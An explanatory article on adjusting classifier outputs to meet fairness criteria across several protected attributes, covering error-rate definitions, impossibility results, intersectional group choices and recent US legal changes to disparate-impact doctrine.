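# Post-processing classifier predictions to remove discrimination across several protected attributes at once

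## What it means to adjust a classifier's predictions for fairness

A classifier is a statistical model that learns from past cases to sort new ones into categories, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. Its predictions can favour some social groups over others. Post-processing methods leave this model, called the base classifier, unchanged and adjust its outputs so that the final decisions meet a stated fairness requirement. The requirement refers to one or more protected attributes, which are characteristics such as sex, race or age on which decisions should not discriminate.

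Researchers in educational testing were discussing separate cut-offs for different groups in the 1970s, before the present debate about fairness in machine learning. Interest revived around 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating whether criminal defendants will reoffend, made different mistakes about black and white defendants.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

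Suppose a lender has 2,000 applicants, half from an ethnic majority and half from a minority (the numbers are invented). The fact to predict, whether a person repays, is the label, and repaying counts as the positive label. For each applicant the model produces a score from 0 to 1, its estimate of the probability that the label is positive. The lender turns scores into decisions with a threshold, here by approving everyone who scores above 0.7. Once the outcomes are known, the tally looks like this:

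| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who repay | 800 | 500 |
| Repayers approved | 720 | 300 |
| Defaulters approved | 60 | 50 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% |
| Approval rate | 78% | 35% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 92% | 86% |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly positive people who receive a positive prediction, which is 720 of 800 in the majority group. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative people who receive a positive prediction, which is 60 of 200 in the same group. A creditworthy minority applicant has a 40% chance of being refused, compared with 10% for a creditworthy majority applicant, even though the lender applied the same threshold to everyone.

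Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR), from 0% at a threshold of 1, where nobody gets a loan, to 100% at a threshold of 0, where everybody does. Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each group has its own curve. For example, lowering the minority's threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 might move the group along its curve from an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 60% to an FPR of 40% and a TPR of 90%. The better a score separates repayers from defaulters, the closer the curve is to the top left corner of the plot.

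### Four fairness criteria

Ŷ is the prediction (1 means approval), Y is the label, and A is the protected attribute. Each criterion below must hold for every pair of groups a and b.

| Criterion | What must be equal | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The rate of positive predictions | $P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=a)=P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=b)$ |
| Equal opportunity | The TPR | $P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=a, Y=1)=P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=b, Y=1)$ |
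| Equalized odds | The TPR and the FPR | $P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=a, Y=y)=P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=b, Y=y)$ for $y=0$ and $y=1$ |
| Predictive parity | The share of positive predictions that are correct | $P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1, A=a)=P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1, A=b)$ |

The lender fails all four. In practice, people rarely insist on exact equality. They usually set a tolerance, which is the largest difference between groups that the requirement allows.

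Demographic parity is the simplest criterion, and it needs no record of who repaid. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to it. A lender could satisfy it by approving qualified borrowers in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each group. And if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor, one that approves exactly the people who will repay. They proposed equalized odds instead, which always permits the perfect predictor. They also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, for cases where what matters is that people who deserve the good outcome have the same chance of getting it in each group.

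Hardt and colleagues calculated how the choice of fairness criterion affects a lender's profit, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 with race as the protected attribute. They imagined a lender that makes money on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and compared its profit under each rule with its profit when it can set each group's threshold freely. A single threshold for all races kept 99.3% of that profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds reduces profit much more than equal opportunity because the lender must classify every group as poorly as the one for which the score works worst.

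Predictive parity means that a positive prediction is right equally often for each group. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, invoked this standard after ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both races. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims were correct and that the unequal error rates followed from predictive parity.

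When groups differ in their share of positives, the four criteria generally cannot all hold exactly. Say the lender somehow reaches a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups. It then approves 680 majority applicants, of whom 640 repay (94%), and 500 minority applicants, of whom 400 repay (80%). Equalized odds holds, while demographic parity and predictive parity both fail. Chouldechova derived the link for predictive parity. With p for a group's share of positives and PPV for the share of its positive predictions that are correct,

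$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot\mathrm{TPR}$$

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different shares of positives, p, their FPRs must differ unless the classifier makes no false positives. In the COMPAS data, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds when p differs. A group's approval rate is p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR, so groups with equal error rates have different approval rates unless TPR equals FPR, which makes the decision unrelated to repayment. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. A score can correspond to the same probability in every group, and have the same average across groups for positives and for negatives, only if prediction is perfect or the groups have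 equal shares of positives. Even satisfying these conditions approximately requires data close to one of those two cases. Adjusting a classifier's outputs therefore requires choosing a fairness criterion.

### Where to intervene

In pre-processing, a developer adjusts the training data, for instance by giving more weight to examples from combinations of group and label that are too rare. This fits into ordinary training with little extra engineering, but Xian and Zhao (2024) point out in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* that cleaned data do not in general guarantee a fair model.

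In-processing builds the fairness requirement into the training objective. Training then searches for the most accurate model that also keeps, for example, the gap in true positive rate between groups below a set tolerance. This gives direct control over the requirement, but it requires specialised optimisation and full access to the training pipeline. Post-processing starts after training ends. A developer can combine both with pre-processing of the training data.

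Post-processing is often the only option because the people answerable for the decisions do not control the model. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) describes two common situations. In one, which hospitals face, a vendor retrains the model on its own schedule. In the other, a programming interface returns predictions but reveals nothing about how the model was built. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of patients on medication for opioid use disorder, recommends adjusting thresholds where the model is fixed and using the other two approaches where the organisation can retrain it.

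More recently, post-processing has been applied to closed large language models. Customers see only such a model's output and at best the probabilities of the output words, so they cannot retrain it for fairness. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) prompted these models to predict both the label and the protected attribute, then fitted a small fair classifier to the resulting probabilities. On five datasets, this gave good accuracy for the fairness it achieved, and with little labelled data it did better than training a fair classifier from scratch.

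Adjusting a model's outputs also takes a fraction of the computation needed to retrain it. An organisation may discover a disparity only when it evaluates a finished model, and retraining a large one can be expensive.

Adjusting a classifier's predictions does not guarantee that they become fairer. Narla applied the widely used threshold optimizer in the open-source package Fairlearn in eight evaluations that included consumer and agricultural lending. The tool narrowed the disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where the groups' rates of positive predictions had differed by more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where they had differed by less than 5 points. In the five cases where it had failed to narrow a large disparity, it succeeded after either setting a minimum group size or choosing the thresholds on data not used to train the model. The cases with small disparities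 are few, but they are a reason to measure the disparity before deciding to correct it.

### The derived predictor

Hardt and colleagues gave the standard formal description of post-processing. They define a derived predictor as a rule, possibly randomized, whose output depends only on the original prediction or score and on the protected attribute. An applicant's income, employment and other characteristics affect the output only through the score. Two minority applicants who both score 0.55 get the same decision, or the same odds of each decision if the rule is randomized.

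Building the rule takes more information than using it. To build it, the lender needs past cases that record score, protected attribute and label together, because the error rates in each group depend on all three. Summary counts of these combinations are enough, without the raw application files. To decide a new case, the lender needs only the score and the applicant's group. A rule that uses the group this way is called attribute-aware, and whether the law permits it is a separate question.

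In the simplest case, the base classifier returns only yes or no. With two groups, a derived predictor is then four probabilities: the chance of final approval for a majority "yes", a majority "no", a minority "yes" and a minority "no". The lender could reach equal opportunity by keeping the first three decisions and approving a random three in four of the rejected minority applicants. This raises the minority's TPR from 60% to 90%, since 150 of the 200 wrongly rejected repayers now get loans, but about 338 more defaulters get loans too. If the lender has the scores, it can instead lower the minority's threshold to 0.4 and reach the same 150 repayers while approving only 150 extra defaulters. Scores show which rejected applicants were close calls, so it is better to adjust scores when they are available. For equalized odds, a separate threshold for each group may not be enough, in which case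 the rule again needs some randomness.

The quality of the result depends on the score. Hardt and colleagues proved that if the score is close to the best possible estimate of the true probabilities, the best rule derived from it is nearly as accurate as the most accurate of all rules that satisfy equalized odds. Even the most accurate fair rule can still perform poorly, and they advise post-processing only when getting better features and more data is no longer possible.

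Hardt and colleagues also warned against reading too much into passing a fairness test. One lending model might use the language an applicant speaks at home, which tracks ethnicity but provides no further information about repayment. Another might use wealth, which affects repayment directly and is unevenly spread between groups. Most people would judge these models differently, yet Hardt and colleagues constructed a pair of cases with this structure in which the statistics of score, label and protected attribute are identical, so no test based only on those three can distinguish them. In their view, a violation is grounds for closer investigation, but neither a violation nor its absence proves anything by itself.

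### Why a second protected attribute changes the problem

So far the lender has looked only at ethnicity. Suppose that it also records sex and that its 1,300 repayers divide as follows. The last column shows approvals after the lender lowered the minority's threshold to 0.4.

| Repayers | Number | Approved, one threshold | Approved, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority men | 500 | 430 | 430 |
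| Majority women | 300 | 290 | 290 |
| Minority men | 150 | 80 | 125 |
| Minority women | 350 | 220 | 325 |

Before the change, men and women had the same TPR of 78% (510 of 650 in each group). The new threshold brings both ethnic groups to 90%, as intended, but leaves men at 85% and women at 95%. The lender did not adjust for sex, but most minority repayers in this example are women, so a rule that helps the minority helps women more than men. If the lender now corrects for sex with another pair of thresholds, it will disturb the balance between the ethnic groups.

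Improving fairness for one protected attribute often reduces it for another. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested eleven methods on five datasets with two protected attributes each. The methods covered all three points of intervention, and three of them were post-processing methods. Improving fairness for one attribute reduced it for the other in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in 88.3% for the worst method. Those figures describe the methods of that time, and in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025), several methods kept the harm to the neglected attribute to 5% or less. However, that paper found no suitable way to make two of the methods it tested handle several attributes at once.

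Even if the side effects are small, the requirement is not guaranteed to hold for both sex and ethnicity. A lender that needs it to hold for both must choose its adjustments jointly. It must also say whether results should be equal between men and women and, separately, between majority and minority, or equal across all four groups in the table.

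## Choosing the groups that must be treated equally

Criteria such as demographic parity compare groups, so someone has to choose the groups before computing any adjustment. The choice is obvious with one protected attribute, but with several, a classifier can satisfy a criterion under one list of groups and violate it under another at the same tolerance.

### Three lists of groups

Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020), in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, set out the three usual options. A lender, for example, can require fairness for each attribute separately, comparing men with women and the majority with the minority. These groups overlap because everyone has both a sex and an ethnicity. The lender can instead compare full intersections, where each group fixes a value for every attribute and each person belongs to exactly one group. The third option has the most groups, because it includes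 every group that fixes the values of any subset of the attributes. For sex, ethnicity and age, these groups include women, older women and older minority women.

| Groups to compare | M attributes with two values each | Sex, race and age with 2, 5 and 4 values |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute by attribute | $2M$ | 2 + 5 + 4 = 11 |
| Every full intersection | $2^M$ | 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 |
| Every subset of the attributes | $3^M$ | 3 × 6 × 5 = 90 |

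The last row adds one to each attribute's number of values because a group can be defined without specifying that attribute. The count includes the whole population, which is the group with no attributes specified.

Each added attribute multiplies the number of intersections, which soon leaves too few people in each to check for equal treatment. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, imagine a European audit with three two-valued attributes, one three-valued attribute, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. Treating each attribute separately gives 30 groups, but combining them gives 2,592 intersections, even without age. An audit of 10,000 people would average about four people per intersection.

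### What single attributes can hide

Suppose a lender's applicants divide into four groups of equal size, with these approval rates:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Minority | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Demographic parity holds exactly between the sexes and between the ethnic groups, yet acceptance rates differ by 20 percentage points between intersections of the two. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) called this fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. In their example, a classifier accepts every black man and every white woman and nobody else. Each sex and each race has an acceptance rate of 50%, but the gap between intersections is 100 points. Such gaps can arise by design or by accident, and the researchers found similar violations after applying standard learning methods to real data.

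With groups of unequal size, the smallest group can fare much worse than the others without any sign of it in the single-attribute figures. Here is an invented case with 1,000 applicants:

| | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority men | 500 | 235 | 47% |
| Majority women | 300 | 165 | 55% |
| Minority men | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| Minority women | 50 | 10 | 20% |

Men, women, the majority and the minority all still have an approval rate of exactly 50%. Minority women receive 15 fewer approvals than they would at a 50% rate, while minority men and majority women each receive 15 more. The 500 majority men receive 15 fewer, which balances the totals. Fifteen people are 30% of the smallest group but only 3% of the largest.

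Real disparities are rarely hidden completely when each attribute is checked separately. Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial systems that classify gender from photographs of faces. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, reports that the systems' error rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for Black women, but at most 12.0% for Black men, 7.1% for white women and 0.3% for white men. The systems did worse on women and on darker-skinned people overall, so checking single attributes would have revealed a problem but understated how badly the systems did on Black women.

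It therefore helps to know what kind of disparity causes a gap between intersections. *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (Kanubala and Valera, 2025) distinguishes disadvantages that add up across attributes from those that arise only in combination. For two attributes, its test adds the rates of two groups that differ in both attributes and subtracts the rates of the other two. If a lender approves 60% of majority men, 40% of majority women, 40% of minority men and 60% of minority women, the test gives 60 + 60 − 40 − 40 = 40 points, although neither attribute has any effect alone. If the rates are instead 60%, 50%, 50% and 40%, the largest gap is still 20 points, but the test gives zero because being a woman lowers the approval rate by 10 points and belonging to the minority lowers it by another 10. In this second case, the gaps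 are visible when each attribute is examined separately, and closing them could also close the gaps between intersections.

Common measures of intersectional unfairness do not distinguish additive disparities from those caused by an interaction between attributes. In simulated loan data, Kanubala and Valera found that these measures rose with either kind of disparity and were higher for the additive kind. The size of that difference depends on how strong they made each bias. Their interaction also affected only Black women, which changes the average for women as a whole. Regardless of these choices, arithmetic shows that the size of the largest gap is not enough to distinguish the two patterns.

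### Why equal intersections are enough

A classifier that satisfies demographic parity among all intersections also satisfies it attribute by attribute. Take women as an example. They consist of separate intersections $g_1,\dots,g_k$, such as majority women and minority women, and $w_j$ is the share of women who belong to $g_j$. Then

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid \text{women})=\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,P(\hat Y=1\mid g_j),\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j=1$$

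The approval rate for women is a weighted average of the rates in the intersections that contain women, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of those rates. The same holds for men. If no two intersections differ by more than the tolerance, then neither do men and women, nor any other pair of groups made up of whole intersections. But intersections can differ by more than the tolerance even when men and women do not, as the 60/40/40/60 table shows.

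The same argument applies to the other criteria, with different weights. For the TPR, $w_j$ is the share of female repayers who belong to $g_j$, and for predictive parity it is the share of approved women who do. Yang and colleagues prove the implication for a broad class of fairness measures that compare each group with the population.

The lender that set separate thresholds for the majority and minority groups had a TPR of 85% for men and 95% for women, a gap of about 9 points before rounding. Across the four intersections, the TPR ranged from 83% for minority men to 97% for majority women, a gap of 13 points. The lender therefore meets a 10-point tolerance when each attribute is checked separately, but not when the intersections are compared.

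The proof also means that listing all 90 groups often adds nothing. If the same tolerance applies to every group, the 40 intersections of sex, race and age guarantee the result for all 90. The extra groups matter only when the tolerance varies by group. The guarantee covers only the recorded attributes, so equality among these 40 groups does not ensure equal treatment of disabled people, for example.

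### Letting small groups differ more

Kearns and colleagues proposed a requirement whose strictness depends on a group's size. For demographic parity, each group g on the list must satisfy

$$P(g)\cdot\bigl|P(\hat Y=1)-P(\hat Y=1\mid g)\bigr|\le\gamma$$

where P(g) is the group's share of the population and γ is a limit chosen in advance. If γ is 0.01, the approval rate of a group that makes up 20% of the population may differ from the overall rate by 5 points. A group that makes up 2% may differ by 50 points. A group below 1% has no protection at all, since even a difference of 100 points satisfies the inequality.

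Multiplying each group's difference in rate by the group's size has a statistical advantage. A limited sample can't give an accurate rate for a tiny group, but it can give good estimates of this product for many groups at once. No imperfect classifier can be fair to every conceivable subgroup, because one such subgroup consists of exactly the people it misclassifies. The groups are therefore restricted to those that a reasonably simple rule on the protected attributes can describe. Even then, finding the worst-treated group can be computationally intractable, although ordinary learning methods worked well enough for the search on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes.

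In the example with 1,000 applicants, minority women make up 5% of the population and their approval rate is 30 percentage points below the average, so multiplying their share by their gap gives 0.015. Majority men make up 50% and are 3 points below the average, which also gives 0.015, so the two groups count as equally badly treated.

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) object in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* that this rule gives the least protection to the minorities who most often face discrimination. Himmelreich and colleagues agree and add that the rule can reward a developer for having less data about a group. Suppose the requirement is applied to accuracy, and a model is 85% accurate overall but 15% accurate for one group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the accuracy gap multiplied by the group's share is 0.007. If the developer collects more data and the group's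 share rises to 20%, the product becomes 0.14, although the model treats the group no worse than before. With γ at 0.01, the model would pass before the extra data were collected and fail afterwards.

Size weighting also breaks the guarantee from the weighted-average proof. Suppose half the population are women, divided equally among ten ethnic groups, and each of these groups has an approval rate 20 points below the overall rate. Each makes up 5% of the population, so the product of its size and its gap is only 0.01, while for women as a whole it is 0.10. A lender using this requirement must therefore list women explicitly, along with every other larger group it wants to protect, which is a reason to use the list of all subsets.

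*MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) implicitly uses a similar weighting. It trains models to reduce the mutual information between decisions and intersections, which measures how strongly the two depend on each other. Mutual information is an average over groups, weighted by group size, so it can stay low even when a small intersection fares badly.

### Bounding ratios instead of differences

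Foulds and colleagues proposed a requirement that ignores group size, which they call differential fairness. For every pair of intersections a and b, and for each possible decision y,

$$e^{-\varepsilon}\le\frac{P(\hat Y=y\mid a)}{P(\hat Y=y\mid b)}\le e^{\varepsilon}$$

When ε is 0, all groups have the same rates. When ε is ln 3, one group may be up to three times as likely as another to get a loan. The definition extends the 80 percent rule, an American guideline under which there is evidence of adverse impact if one group's rate of a favourable outcome is below 80% of another's. The 80% threshold corresponds to ε = −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.223. In the 60/40/40/60 example the ratio is 40/60, or 67%, so the lender fails the rule when groups are defined by sex and ethnicity together (ε ≈ 0.405), although ε is 0 for each attribute separately.

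Differential fairness is stricter than the 80 percent rule because it covers refusals as well as approvals. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 96% of another, the second group is refused twice as often, which gives ε ≈ 0.69. Under a limit on the difference between approval rates, the same disparity would count as only 2 percentage points. Whether it should be considered serious depends on how much harm a refusal does.

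The guarantee for larger groups holds here too, since averaging cannot push a rate outside the range of the intersections. Foulds and colleagues illustrate it with an invented set of university admissions, adapted from medical data:

| | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) | 88% |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 72% |
| Both races | 78% | 83% | |

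Gender A has the higher admission rate within each race but the lower rate overall, because most of its applicants belong to race 2, where admission is less likely. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Even with this reversal, ε is higher among the four intersections (1.51) than between the genders (0.23) or the races (0.87). The value of 1.51 comes from the refusal rates, which are 31% for gender B applicants of race 2 and 7% for gender A applicants of race 1.

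*Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) extends the definition to true and false positive rates and equalized odds. It proves that fairness among intersections again carries over to every subset of the attributes, and it introduces a post-processing method that adjusts the predictions for each intersection separately.

The choice of measure affects which model looks fair. Foulds and colleagues trained models on American census data to predict high incomes. An ordinary model had an ε of 1.65. Training to minimize the size-weighted measure reduced ε only to 1.33, while training aimed at the 80 percent rule reduced it to 0.38 and lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 82.3%. These values of ε come from the models' predicted probabilities. When the researchers counted yes-or-no decisions instead, the two models trained for fairness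 had much closer values, 1.84 and 1.68, and neither came near meeting the 80 percent rule.

### Are finer groups always better?

Kong argues that adding attributes leads to a dilemma, even though equality among intersections implies equality among larger groups. She imagines a company whose hiring model favours Asian men with work visas and degrees from East Coast universities over Asian men with American citizenship and degrees from West Coast universities. If the second group deserves protection, there is no natural point at which to stop dividing groups. Thirty binary attributes make more than a billion groups, most of them empty, and further division eventually leaves only individuals. If the company stops earlier, it has to choose which groups count, and checking only race and sex can then be criticised for leaving groups out, just as checking only race can.

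One way to limit the splitting of groups is to use only the attributes that the law protects. Kong replies that this may stop the splitting but leaves out people whom the law does not yet protect, and she gives sexual orientation and gender identity as examples of recent additions. Another way is to keep only groups with enough data. Kong rejects this too, because discrimination may be the reason that a group is scarce in the data. Some lists are still better justified than others. A long history of discrimination is a reason to protect Asian women that has no obvious parallel for graduates of West Coast universities. But Kong's argument does establish that the reasons for a list must be moral and political, and that a convenient sample size cannot replace them.

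*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) finds no adequate moral justification for considering only single attributes, and no clear point at which to stop combining them. It also notes that thousands of requirements could leave an optimization problem with a poor solution or none. For the criteria discussed here, a poor solution is more likely than none, because a classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies these criteria for all groups at once, as Kearns and colleagues note.

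Himmelreich and colleagues accept that intersections matter but doubt that comparing measured rates is the right way to protect them. In a group of one person, a model is either 0% or 100% accurate, so exact equality among very small groups is meaningless. They suggest replacing equality with sufficiency, which requires the model to perform at or above a set level for every group. With a floor of 80% accuracy, groups at 95%, 90% and 82% would all pass, but they would fail a rule that allowed gaps of at most 10 points. A developer can achieve equality by making the model worse for the best-served group, but cannot meet a floor that way. However, sufficiency permits large gaps above the floor, and someone has to justify the floor.

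Later work has mostly kept equality as the aim and changed what counts as a violation. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) counts only the part of a disparity that sampling error cannot explain, on the grounds that correcting noise reduces accuracy without any benefit. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, likewise found that standard measures often flag intersectional groups because of noise alone. Discounting noise avoids these false alarms, but a small group's real disadvantage may go uncorrected until more data is available.

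Some objections apply however finely the groups are divided. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) raises the reference class problem. Each person belongs to many groups with different statistics, so no group's figures settle whether that person was treated fairly. Kong questions whether equal rates are fair at all. If a philosophy department admits 10 of its 30 white male applicants and 1 of its 3 Black female applicants, the admission rates are equal, but she argues that undoing the effects of past exclusion may require a higher rate for the Black women. A lender that accepts this argument needs a different fairness criterion, because changing the list of groups would not address it.

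### What speaks for each choice

Attribute-by-attribute fairness is the easiest to achieve and check, because it involves few groups and most of them are large. Yang and colleagues regard it as a broad measure of fairness that is much easier to enforce than intersectional fairness. It is most defensible when disparities are roughly additive across attributes, which a lender can test on its existing decisions, and least defensible when people in one small intersection fare much worse than the disparities for each attribute suggest.

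Full intersections are better when there are two or three attributes with few values and enough people in each combination. Requiring equal treatment across them rules out fairness gerrymandering on the recorded attributes, and any larger group formed by combining them is protected at the same tolerance. With many attributes, the requirement may be impossible to verify, and *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* considers post-processing impractical when the number of intersections becomes very large.

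Listing every subset makes sense when larger groups should meet a stricter standard. A lender might allow a 10-point gap between intersectional groups, for which its estimates are rough, but only a 3-point gap between men and women.

The methods of Yang and colleagues accept any list of groups based on the protected attributes, so a list can also mix single attributes with combinations. With two sexes, five races and four age bands, a lender worried mainly about minority women could require equality among the ten combinations of sex and race and, separately, among the four age bands. This list has 14 groups, compared with 40 if all three attributes are combined. It guarantees fairness by sex, race and age, and leaves only the combinations that involve age unprotected.

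## Whether the law allows protected attributes to be used in the adjustment

The simplest adjustment sets a separate threshold for each group, which may be unlawful because it treats people differently based on their ethnicity or sex. Leaving the model alone may also be unlawful if it refuses one group much more often than another. A lender that approves minority applicants who score above 0.4 and majority applicants who score above 0.7 lowers the risk of claims from minority applicants, but gives a majority applicant who scored 0.55 grounds for a claim.

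### The conflict in American law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main employment statute, covers both. The Supreme Court interpreted it to cover disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), and Congress added the doctrine to the statute in 1991. The complainant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, the complainant can win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparity that the employer refused to adopt.

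An adjusted version of the employer's own model could serve as that alternative, but the same 1991 law rules out the simplest way of adjusting it. Before the law, public employment agencies had been ranking job seekers by their percentile within their own racial group. The provision, 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(l), forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate thresholds for men and women are different cut-offs in this sense, as are separate thresholds for the four combinations of sex and ethnicity. An employer could argue that a model that ranks CVs is not a "test", but that is a weak argument on which to base a hiring system. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) concludes that the ban makes post-processing difficult to justify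 in employment.

Ricci v. DeStefano (2009) shows that an employer trying to avoid disparate-impact liability can commit disparate treatment. White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, had outscored others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. Before acting on race, an employer needs a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and New Haven had only a statistical gap in exam results.

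According to *Case Study* (2020), which concerns a model for directing people with repeated minor offences to social services, Kroll and colleagues suggested that Ricci might forbid any after-the-fact adjustment based on protected attributes, while others read the ruling less strictly. The Court did say that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. New Haven's firefighters had already studied for the exam and taken it. A lender that sets its rule before anyone applies does not upset applicants' expectations in the same way, though it would still have to defend using race in the rule.

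### Fair lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. It does not expressly ban different cut-offs for different groups, but a threshold that depends on ethnicity very likely counts as disparate treatment. Age is a partial exception, because Regulation B, which implements the Act, has long allowed lenders to use age in a statistically sound scoring system, provided that it does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. A lender that wants to correct for sex, race and age together may therefore have some freedom to use age that it lacks for sex and race.

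Special-purpose credit programs used to be the one way lenders could openly favour disadvantaged groups. In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalized a rule that stops commercial lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programs. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* quotes the bureau's reasoning that such a program "inherently discriminates against ineligible individuals". The same reasoning would apply to setting a lower threshold for a minority group.

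### What has changed since April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability and to remove it from their rules. Federal agencies are therefore less likely to sue. But the law firm Baker Donelson points out in *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* that an executive order generally does not change the law and that courts have the final say.

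In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) eliminated disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The housing department proposed a similar step in January 2026, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. The CFPB's April rule ends the use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and takes effect 90 days after publication, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on inadvertent bias in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Those guidelines contain the 80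 percent rule.

The broadest attack on disparate-impact doctrine came on 9 June 2026 from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the office concluded that the EEOC's reading of the statute is unconstitutional because it pushes employers towards race-based decisions. The office reads disparate impact as only a way to expose practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination. Under that reading, any practice with a plausible link to the job is lawful, and an alternative counts only if it serves the employer equally well, including on cost. Few post-processed models would qualify as such an alternative. In the credit-score study by Hardt and colleagues, the lender made less profit under equal opportunity than under a single threshold, and an employer facing a comparable loss could reject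 the fairer rule on cost alone.

The opinion guides federal agencies and does not bind courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private claims under Title VII and claims under state law survive. Mortgage lenders also remain exposed whatever the housing department does to its regulations, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does, so the CFPB's retreat matters more there. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules of their own. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations, including that its automated underwriting unfairly disadvantaged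 Black and Hispanic applicants.

### Rules that never read the attribute

A lender can fit an adjustment on data that record ethnicity and then apply it without looking at any applicant's ethnicity. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) disputes the assumption, made in many machine-learning papers, that such a rule cannot amount to disparate treatment. Its reason is that a system can infer race or sex from its other inputs and act on the inference. The paper's classifiers work on photographs. It argues that anyone who denies that such classifiers could produce disparate treatment must also deny that people can discriminate on the basis of appearance.

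The Office of Legal Counsel's position would cover even rules without any such inference. In its view, a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance, and the victims are the members of the group that is "balanced down". The office was writing mainly about actions that governments take or pressure others to take. If courts adopt this reasoning more widely, it will apply equally to post-processing and to fairness constraints imposed during training, since both aim to change results by group.

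A pending Supreme Court case may settle part of this question. On 19 October 2026, the Court agreed to hear parents who say that Montgomery County, Maryland, designed its admissions to four selective middle schools to reduce the share of Asian American students. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that a lower court dismissed the case and the appeals court upheld the dismissal because these students still won places at a higher rate than their share of applicants. The justices will decide whether people who challenge a race-neutral policy must show that it harmed their group disproportionately.

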